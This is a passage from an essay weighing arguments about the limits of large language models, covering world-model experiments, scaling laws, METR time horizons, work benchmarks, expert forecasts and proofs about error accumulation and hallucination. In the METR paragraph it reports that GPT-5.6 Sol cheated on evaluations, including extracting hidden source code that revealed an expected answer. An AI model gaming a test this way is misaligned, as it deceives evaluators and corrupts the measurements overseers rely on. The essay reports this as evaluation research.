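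A probe might still detect information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore changed the network's internal numbers until the probe's output indicated a different disc on one square, then let the network continue. Its predictions now matched the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the change had made no difference. This worked even for positions that no legal game could reach, so the network evidently uses its internal board to predict moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen, and found that they also learned the layout of the board.

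These experiments refute the general claim that predicting sequences can teach a network only surface patterns, but they don't show that a network trained this way learns how a kitchen works. In Othello the list of moves completely determines the board, and the researchers knew in advance what to look for. They found a record of the current position, which is only part of a world model.

### Orbits without gravity

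Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, got a much less favorable result. Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would go, but Isaac Newton explained their paths by a force that also governs much else. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts like Kepler has also learned the force Newton described. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the coordinates of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, even in systems outside its training data.

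Then they fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives this as

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The network's forces were poor. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described its answers, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

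The test may have been unfair in one respect. The force depends on a planet's mass, but a heavy planet and a light one at the same distance follow almost the same path, so a list of positions contains very little information about mass. This would not explain, however, why three of the five formulas leave out distance. The network seems to have learned a collection of shortcuts that work only for orbits.

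Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned an Othello network to output the whole board. It often got discs wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. The network had recovered as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move. This is compatible with what Li and colleagues found, because a network can use an internal board for the task it was trained on and still fail to use it properly when it learns another.

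The method assumes that the way a network extrapolates from a few new examples reveals its world model. That is reasonable, since people use their own world models to extrapolate. But the network was trained only on coordinates and for a single task. A network trained on thousands of different tasks might not learn the same shortcuts, because some of them would fail on each task.

### What a competent agent must contain

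*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) supports that suspicion with a mathematical proof that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, whatever its design or training.

The proof recovers a model of the environment from the agent's choices. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with some probability, and the agent's goal is to press it 100 times and see the door open either at most 30 times or more than 30 times. The agent must commit to one of these outcomes with its first action, and a competent agent will pick the more likely one. The test is repeated with thresholds of 31, 32 and so on, and the threshold at which the agent changes its choice shows the probability that its behaviour implies. Doing this for every situation and action produces a complete model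 of the environment.

Let P be the true probability of some outcome, P̂ the estimate extracted from the agent, n the number of steps in the longest goals it can handle, and δ its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose an outcome has a probability of 0.5 and an agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.5). If the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, the estimate is correct to within 0.1. For an accuracy of 0.01, it would have to handle 10,001 steps. Richens and colleagues show in a second theorem that an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action needs no world model.

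The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and rules that never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other and see everything relevant. A street meets none of these conditions exactly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment. The original theorem also requires the agent to be competent across a set of goals, although an experiment in a world of 20 states still recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some of those goals.

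Richens and colleagues take their theorem as a reason to build world models explicitly, which is LeCun's approach. But the theorem can equally be used against him, because it implies that an LLM agent that handled long tasks well enough would have a world model even if nobody had designed one. LeCun is right that agents need to predict the consequences of their actions, but we have to look at what LLMs achieve to find out whether they can. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to GPT-6 Astra's success in the ARC-AGI-3 games, since each game has its own fixed goal, but it is hard to see how Astra could have succeeded without predicting what its moves would do. This success doesn't settle whether LLMs can predict the consequences of actions in the physical world.

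### Cars, robots and practice

When Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied on 22 November, "We have superintelligence but we still don't have level-5 autonomous driving" (NDTV, 2026). He added that most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours, while Musk's companies have billions of hours of training data. He also said that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training.

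Level 5, the top of the scale that engineers use for automated driving, means that a car can drive itself anywhere and in any conditions that a human driver could manage. A Level 4 car can drive itself only within set limits. In 2025, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, was running paid Level 4 taxis in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It confines them to areas it has prepared for, can suspend the service in severe weather, and employs remote staff who advise a car when its software can't resolve a situation.

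One user objected to LeCun that superhuman self-driving cars are already taking customers, so the definition of Level 5 hardly matters. "Superhuman" is defensible for safety, since Waymo's own study of 56.7 million driverless miles found fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. But the cars operate only in limited areas, which matters to people who live elsewhere. LeCun was also talking about generality, such as a person's ability to learn to drive in Phoenix and then drive in Norway.

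Another user pointed out that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. At 16 waking hours a day, that comes to about 100,000 hours of seeing, moving and judging distances before the first driving lesson. The objection greatly weakens the argument from the teenager's 20 hours of driving practice, but doesn't defeat it, because a billion hours of driving data is still equivalent to 10,000 such childhoods. V-JEPA 2 is a closer comparison. It learned from ten times as many hours of video as a teenager has been awake, and then needed only 62 hours of robot data. So a network can also learn a physical skill from a little practice after a lot of watching, though the skill V-JEPA 2 learned, moving cups, is simpler than driving.

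A third user compared LeCun's post to mocking ChatGPT in 2024 for miscounting the letters in "strawberry", a fault that didn't last. Driving has proved much harder to automate, and companies have been working on it since the 2000s. None of the objections that NDTV quotes challenged what LeCun said about robots. Robots have also improved. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed its model π0.5 tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, although it still made mistakes. The model was built on a network that had first learned from pictures and text, so language training seems to be a useful start for physical action, whereas LeCun presents it as a distraction.

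LeCun's comparison also mixes up different systems. Claude helped with the proof, but nobody has trained it to drive. The software in driverless cars already learns from video and other sensors, as he recommends, and it hasn't reached Level 5 either. Any argument from the lack of Level 5 cars against current methods of learning would therefore apply to his own too.

### Whether AGI needs a body

Few people would call driving an intellectual task, or think that a physicist who becomes paralysed has lost her general intelligence. Morris and her colleagues left physical tasks out of their levels of AGI. Hassabis said at Davos that AGI must have all the cognitive capabilities of humans, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. According to Kahn, Hassabis thought in January that AI was "nowhere near" this, but the gaps he listed were learning from few examples, continual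 learning, long-term memory, reasoning and planning, not the lack of a body.

She would still know that a full glass spills when it tips. Many intellectual jobs require this kind of physical understanding. An architect has to foresee how people will move through a building, and an engineer has to notice that a technician's hand won't fit behind the pump. An AI that lacked this understanding would fall short of AGI even if AGI required no physical work. LeCun's objection would therefore succeed if text, pictures and simulations could not teach it. The failure of self-driving cars to drive everywhere is poor evidence of that, because driving also demands split-second reactions and extreme reliability, which an architect can do without. A better test would be to give LLMs and people the same unfamiliar physical problems on paper and compare how well they predict what will go wrong.

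Plumbers, nurses and removal workers need physical skill. An AI could be generally intelligent but unable to do any of these jobs, and it could be dangerous without even basic dexterity.

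## Returns from more data and computing power

When a network lacks a skill, its developers can usually give it more examples, more parameters and longer training. Sublime's fourth premise is that these measures bring smaller and smaller gains, and eventually none. He uses it to rule out an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself until it far surpasses people.

### Sublime's learning function

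Sublime pictures the problems in a field as points on a line. The training examples cover one stretch of the line, and after training the network can handle a stretch that may be narrower or wider. A function L compares the two. It is negative if the network fails even on its training examples, zero if it can handle those and nothing else, and positive if it generalises. L depends on the complexity of the problem (C_X), the complexity of the model (C_A) and the number of examples relative to each (S_X and S_A), with S_X also reflecting how representative the examples are. Sublime gives L five properties:

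∂L/∂C_X ≤ 0, ∂L/∂S_X ≥ 0, ∂L/∂S_A ≥ 0

L → 0 as S_X → ∞, L → 0 as S_A → ∞

L never rises as the problem gets harder and never falls as the number of examples grows, yet it approaches zero as that number grows without limit.

These properties can't all hold for a network that generalises. Suppose L is 0.3 with a million examples. More examples cannot lower it, so it is still at least 0.3 with a billion and never approaches zero. The properties can all hold only if L is zero or negative everywhere, which would mean that no network ever learns to handle more than its examples. But Sublime's account of self-play starts with a network that generalises, so L must be positive. Sublime's AAAI reprint contains only the abstract, so there is no second version of the equation to check.

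A kinder reading is that L counts only the problems beyond the training examples. L would then rise at first and later fall, reaching zero once the examples cover the whole line. Sublime's inequalities would describe only the early part. This reading makes sense, but the fall in L would not prevent AGI, because L reaches zero only when the network has nothing left to learn in that field. Sublime also thinks the line for general intelligence is probably infinite, in which case no finite set of examples could cover it.

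In self-play, a network produces new examples by playing against itself, learns from them and starts the next round stronger. Sublime also infers from the limits of L that this improvement "will decrease and stop at some point", but gains can shrink towards zero without their total having any limit. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually add up to more than any number you choose, while gains of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never add up to more than 2. The equation doesn't determine which pattern a network follows.

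Even a fixed limit could lie far above human ability. AlphaGo Zero may well have had a limit, but it still surpassed the best human players. By Sublime's own account, it reached a decent level after about 15 million games in three days, and after some 200 million more, neither people nor earlier programs could challenge it.

Sublime restricts the claim to a fixed architecture and a fixed problem. People who expect an intelligence explosion usually imagine AI designing its successors, so the architecture would change. He replies that a new architecture has to start training from scratch. That is expensive, but the new network can still outperform its predecessor once trained.

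### What the scaling laws predict

There is a much better argument for diminishing returns. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and measured how well each predicted new text. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of p, its error on that token is −ln p. A probability of 1 gives an error of 0, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. When the researchers chose the best model size for each budget and supplied enough data, the average error followed

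E = (C₀/C)^0.05

where C is the computing power used in training, measured as the total number of calculations, and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the computing power multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a cut of about 11 per cent. Halving the error takes 2²⁰ times the computing power, or about a million times as much. A survey of later research in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found that nearly all studies that fit this kind of formula get an exponent of about 0.05.

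The error can't fall to zero, because nobody can predict exactly how a stranger will finish a letter. Many researchers therefore add a floor, E∞:

E = E∞ + A · C^(−α)

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) identifies this floor with the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that remains however good the model is. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and estimated the floor at 1.69 (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022). Their formula gives an error of about 1.94 for Chinchilla, their own 70-billion-parameter model. If the estimate is right, no amount of computing power could have removed more than about an eighth of Chinchilla's error.

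These formulas describe observed patterns, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating them as universal theorems. Still, their predictions have been accurate. For example, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final error on a collection of the company's own code using models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power.

Scaling laws also apply to a particular way of training. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that developers should spend a larger computing budget mostly on bigger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Their model, Chinchilla, clearly outperformed the earlier model Gopher on the same computing budget, with four times the data and a quarter of the parameters. Better methods can therefore bring improvements that would have required many times the computing power according to the old curve.

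### Why small falls in error can matter

A model can learn arithmetic while its error barely falls, because the error is an average over all tokens and few of them depend on anything difficult. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the answer to a calculation, and that a model gives the right answer a probability of 1 per cent before it learns to calculate and 90 per cent afterwards. The error on those tokens falls from 4.6 to 0.1, but the average falls by only 0.0045, or about a quarter of 1 per cent of Chinchilla's error.

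Small improvements in accuracy per step can let a model complete much longer tasks. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent, it has an even chance of completing a task of 693 steps, about ten times as long.

Sublime says statistical tools can debunk the "emergent" abilities of LLMs. He cites Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that many of these abilities seem to appear suddenly because researchers score answers as either right or wrong. With a finer measure, the improvement looks gradual. This is a good reason to doubt that the abilities appear suddenly, but the models still acquired them.

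The scaling laws above also cover only training to predict text. From late 2024, developers put much more effort into reinforcement learning and into reasoning models, which use extra computing power on each question to write out long reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested what models can do without this reasoning. GPT-5.5 had an even chance of answering questions that take a person about three minutes, and the figure for frontier models has doubled roughly every year since 2019. When recent models can reason in writing and use tools, they complete some programming tasks that take people many hours. The two sets of tasks differ, so we can't tell exactly how much the written reasoning helps, but it evidently helps a lot.

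Companies could quickly increase the computing power they used for reinforcement learning at first because it started as a small share of the total. A company that uses 1 per cent of its computing power this way can increase that tenfold with little effect on its other work, but once the share reaches half, the company cannot even double it without taking everything from other training or buying more computers. Some of the recent speed may therefore be temporary.

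### Data, money and electricity

Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. That year Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Under Hoffmann's rule, training on the whole stock, twenty times as much text as Llama 3.1 used, would require a model twenty times as large and therefore 400 times the computing power. With an exponent of 0.05, that increase in computing power would cut the error by about 26 per cent. Halving the error would take a thousand times as much text as Llama 3.1 used, or fifty times the estimated stock.

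Developers can repeat text, use video, or have models generate their own exercises. Generated exercises work best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics, and are less useful for teaching a model to judge a novel.

Money is a looser limit on scaling for now. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that global corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before. Five more years of growth at that rate would take their spending to $12.6 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of current world output. Growth in spending will have to slow well before then unless AI makes the economy much larger.

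Electricity is also a physical constraint. In September 2026 Epoch ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A million such centres would need over 250 times the electricity the world generates. Better chips would reduce the electricity needed, but nobody expects them to become a million times more efficient in the next few years.

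Adding data and computing power alone will therefore not reduce prediction error much further. Better methods may reduce it more. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language modelling had halved about every eight months. At that pace, reaching the same level takes a tenth of the computing power after a little over two years.

### Time horizons

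Prediction error is a poor guide to what a model can do, so researchers also measure performance on tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time skilled people need for tasks at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. It does not measure how long the model itself works.

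METR fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the 50 per cent horizon and β determines how sharply success falls on longer tasks. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model succeeds half the time on four-hour tasks and 80 per cent of the time on one-hour tasks. An employer who needs reliable work should therefore look at a much shorter horizon than the one in most headlines.

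The 50 per cent horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled roughly every seven months, but estimates of the doubling time since 2024 range from three months to a little over four. The exact values are uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks, and a further correction by METR in March lowered some recent values by up to 20 per cent.

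Later models became too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at "at least" 16 hours and considers anything above that unreliable, because it is hard to tell where a model would start to fail when it solves nearly every task. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports a higher rate of detected cheating for Sol than for any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR counts such attempts.

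*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, appeared on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at judgment than at programming. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

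This somewhat supports the suspicion that models learn best where a program can check their answers. It doesn't show that their judgment has stopped improving, because that would require results on the same tasks from several generations of models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single index. Its statistical model uses the pattern of scores to estimate how hard each test is and how capable each AI model is, so AI models can be compared even if they took different tests. This keeps the index usable when models reach full marks on an older test.

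GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The best score rose by 16.5 points in the first 21 months and about 25 in the next 21. The scale is arbitrary, so a rise from 150 to 160 may matter more or less than one from 130 to 140, but these scores show no sign that progress is slowing. However, companies spent far more in the second period, so each point may have cost more, which would be a sign of diminishing returns.

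METR also investigated whether AI is speeding up its own development at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes its conclusion that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Sublime's fixed architecture leaves out this kind of feedback, though a doubled rate is far from an explosion. The same commentary acknowledges that the public models alone could also fit a single jump followed by steady progress. The stronger case for acceleration depends on unreleased models, and outsiders cannot check METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, the part most relevant to future progress, because Anthropic redacted it.

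### Tests on real work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects, including architectural plans, animations, data analysis and sound editing. The projects took people a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200. Human experts compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

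When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the projects. By October 2026, Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25 per cent and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83 per cent, a difference of one project in 240. The best models still fail at almost four projects in five, but the highest success rate rose more than eightfold in a year.

Better models explain only part of that rise. The first agents had $30 to spend on each project. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, later agents had $50 ($150 for Claude Fable 5), up to 24 hours, and a second agent to criticise their work. These changes make the test more realistic but the early and late scores harder to compare.

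Clients would notice many of the remaining faults. When asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and unfinished. An automated judge that had matched human verdicts on earlier models gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9 per cent, compared with 6.25 per cent from human judges. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

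The results also make it hard to extend METR's time horizons to other work. A 16-hour horizon in programming does not mean that a model can do any job that takes a person 16 hours. Models were no less successful on the projects that took people longer. They could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe a piece of music that a skilled professional could write down quickly.

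Scores on two other tests differ widely. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* consists of professional tasks whose outcomes a program can verify, and Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9 per cent of the 122 public ones. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports on GDPx, a test from the research firm SemiAnalysis that puts agents in realistic workplaces for up to eight hours. In its finance tasks, an agent has to find what it needs among thousands of files. Opus 5.5 came first on GDPx with 12 per cent, and every model scored zero in law. Safety filters lowered some of the scores, so GDPx partly measures what companies allow their models to do.

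Even high scores on such tests would not mean that AI could take over whole occupations. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that involves talking to clients, though a designer may spend half a project finding out what the client wants.

Research is even less well defined. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the original authors may have favoured their own approach, but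 their verdict fits METR's finding that models are better at carrying out research than at deciding what is worth doing.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart implies, and he thinks the gap is growing. He reports that the length of task models could complete in OpenAI's internal work, at an 80 per cent success rate, grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. There is good reason to expect a gap between tests and real work, because test designers prefer tasks with clear answers. But staff also tend to give better models harder and vaguer assignments, which would hold down the measured success rate even as the models improved.

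### What experts expected

In the AAAI survey, 76 per cent of researchers doubted that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. The question set no deadline, so the passing of a date cannot prove the majority wrong. It also did not specify which approaches counted as current.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected in April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. An ordinary adult would fall far short of this definition, so a forecast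 of 2050 is compatible with human-level AI arriving much earlier.

Researchers' forecasts of when machines will outperform human workers can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. It asked others the same about every occupation, and the date for a 50 per cent chance was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first. The 69-year gap between them is also much larger than the 13 years by which the forecast for tasks had moved since the previous year's survey, when the date was 2060.

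Earlier forecasts have often been wrong, some too optimistic and others too pessimistic. Among the optimistic ones, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still employ them.

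Recent forecasts of AI's test results have mostly been too low. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Models from two companies reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. In 2026 the institute said the latest test results suggested that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

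So people have tended to expect too little of AI on tests and too much of it in jobs. Both errors are now at issue in the dispute over AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts Anthropic's rate of progress several months ahead of the scenario, while Naam estimates that the real tasks OpenAI's models can handle are much shorter than the scenario projected. Both could be right if AI speeds up research mainly by doing many short tasks that people choose.

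## Mathematical arguments for permanent limits

A mathematical proof could show that a limit on LLMs is permanent, since it would also cover models that nobody has built yet. A low test score can't do this because the next model may do better. Several researchers have offered such proofs, or arguments close to them. The disputes are mostly about whether the assumptions fit real systems, and less about the mathematics.

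### Errors that accumulate

LeCun has argued since 2023 that small errors must ruin an LLM's long answers, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) attributes to him and others the view that LLMs are "exponentially diverging diffusion processes". If a model goes wrong at each step with probability e, and any error spoils the result, the chance of success after n steps is

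(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1 per cent, the model completes 100 steps only 37 per cent of the time.

This calculation assumes that the error rate is the same at every step, whatever came before. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that grammar and context almost completely determine most tokens, so errors concentrate in a few key ones. Suppose a 1,000-token answer has 20 key tokens, each with a 1 per cent error rate, and the other 980 practically never go wrong. The chance of success is then 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent.

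Errors can also make later errors more likely. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* found that models predicted the last digit of an answer more accurately when the earlier digits were correct. One possible reason is that a model continues whatever kind of text it finds, including bad arithmetic. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this effect with a simple formula for the error rate at step t:

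qₜ ≈ q(1 + c)^(t−1)

Here q is the error rate when everything so far is correct, and c is the influence of earlier errors. If q is 0.1 per cent and c is 0.01, the error rate reaches 14 per cent by step 500. These values are illustrative, since the paper doesn't estimate c from data. But *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar acceleration of errors in repetitive tasks. Accuracy typically collapsed between 10 and 300 items, long before the models' context windows were full.

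The other assumption is that errors are never corrected. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states this explicitly in its own proof of decay, which requires that later tokens never undo an earlier error. That is reasonable for an email already sent, but not for a draft. Reasoning models often check their work and revise it. If a model finds and fixes 90 per cent of its errors, an error rate of 1 per cent per step becomes 0.1 per cent, and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37 to 90 per cent.

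Voting, which Cognizant's Tower of Hanoi system used, can help even more. If three copies of a model each have an independent 1 per cent chance of error, a majority will be wrong only 0.03 per cent of the time. With five copies, this falls to 0.001 per cent. But voting works only if the copies make different mistakes, and copies with the same weights will often make the same mistakes.

METR's time horizons provide a rough test of the assumption of a constant error rate. If a model fails at a rate of λ per minute of task length, its chance of completing a task of t minutes is e^(−λt), where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. This chance falls to 80 per cent at t = 0.223/λ and to 50 per cent at t = 0.693/λ, so the 50 per cent horizon should be about 3.1 times the 80 per cent horizon, whatever the value of λ. METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.5 were 289 minutes for the 50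 per cent horizon and 27 minutes for the 80 per cent horizon, a ratio of 10.7. With a constant error rate, an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes would imply a 50 per cent horizon of only about 84 minutes.

So Opus 4.5 did much better on long tasks than its failures on short ones would suggest. It may have been repairing its errors, or some tasks may be hard for reasons unrelated to their length, which would make success fall more slowly as tasks get longer even without repair. METR also measures length by how long humans take, not by how many steps the model takes, and both estimates are uncertain. The figures are evidence against a single constant error rate, but they don't establish what should replace it.

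### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, set out to prove that no LLM can avoid false answers altogether. They imagine a world where every question has exactly one correct answer, and they count any other answer as a hallucination. They define an LLM as any computer program that always produces an output, so their argument doesn't depend on how the LLM is designed or trained.

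The proof is a diagonal argument, a method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models and all the questions. Then choose the correct answers so that the first model is wrong about the first question, the second model about the second question, and so on. With three models and three yes-or-no questions, it might look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
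|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | yes | no |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **yes** |
| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

The correct answers are the opposite of those on the diagonal, so every model makes at least one mistake. The same method works for an infinite list. Xu and colleagues include every stage of each model's training in the list, so further training cannot eliminate every mistake. In a second theorem, they choose a correct answer to each question that differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, so each model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

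The proof makes the correct answers depend on what the models say. It shows that for any list of models, there is some possible world in which they are all wrong, but it doesn't show that we live in that world. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) still concludes from a similar proof that every LLM, however large or well trained, will hallucinate on some specific queries.

Xu and colleagues also give examples that need no specially constructed world. One is the task of listing every string of a given length in a two-letter alphabet. There are about 10¹⁵ strings of 50 letters, far more than any LLM could write out. A person writing one a second would need 36 million years, so the task doesn't put LLMs at much of a disadvantage compared with people.

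Even infinitely many errors can be too rare to matter. A model that failed only on questions over a million words long would have infinitely many failures, but hardly anyone would notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) takes this general position, as its title indicates.

A model can also decline to answer. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but they reply that once it answers any question outside its training data, that answer is wrong in some possible world. They also accept that their theorem doesn't apply to a model with a search engine or database, because such a model can learn about the world from something other than training examples. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) counts even silence or refusal as failure. Its example is a request for a grammatical sentence that the model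 can't generate, but a person asked for a sentence they can't produce would fail too.

### Facts seen once and tests that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower bound on how often an LLM will make false statements. It starts from the idea that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. An LLM can be used as a judge that accepts any statement to which it gives a high enough probability. If this judge is tested on an equal mixture of true statements and random false ones, the LLM's rate of false statements must be at least twice the judge's error rate, apart from some correction terms.

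Birthdays are a good example because they follow no pattern. A model that has never seen someone's birthday can only guess. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

To estimate how many facts are missing from the training data, Kalai and colleagues count the facts that appear exactly once. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds and five of them are the only ones of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 5 per cent. Similarly, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved an earlier version of this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The 2025 version covers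 questions and the answer "I don't know":

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, s is the share of facts seen once, m is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training examples and δ is a measure of miscalibration, explained below. The bound holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent. For birthdays, m is 364. With a billion examples, s at 20 per cent and δ at zero, the error rate must be at least 18.9 per cent.

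A model can escape this bound by abstaining, because abstaining can raise δ, the difference between how often the judge accepts the model's statements and how often it accepts the training data. Training to predict text keeps δ small, because a large difference would increase the prediction error. But a program that answers from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else never makes a false statement if the database is correct. It no longer imitates its training data, so its δ is large and the bound no longer implies that it must make errors. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which are LLMs trained only to predict text.

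They blame its persistence in finished products mainly on tests. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right therefore scores better on average than honesty. Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 90 per cent the penalty is nine points. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score from answering is

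p − 9(1 − p)

which is above zero only when p exceeds 0.9.

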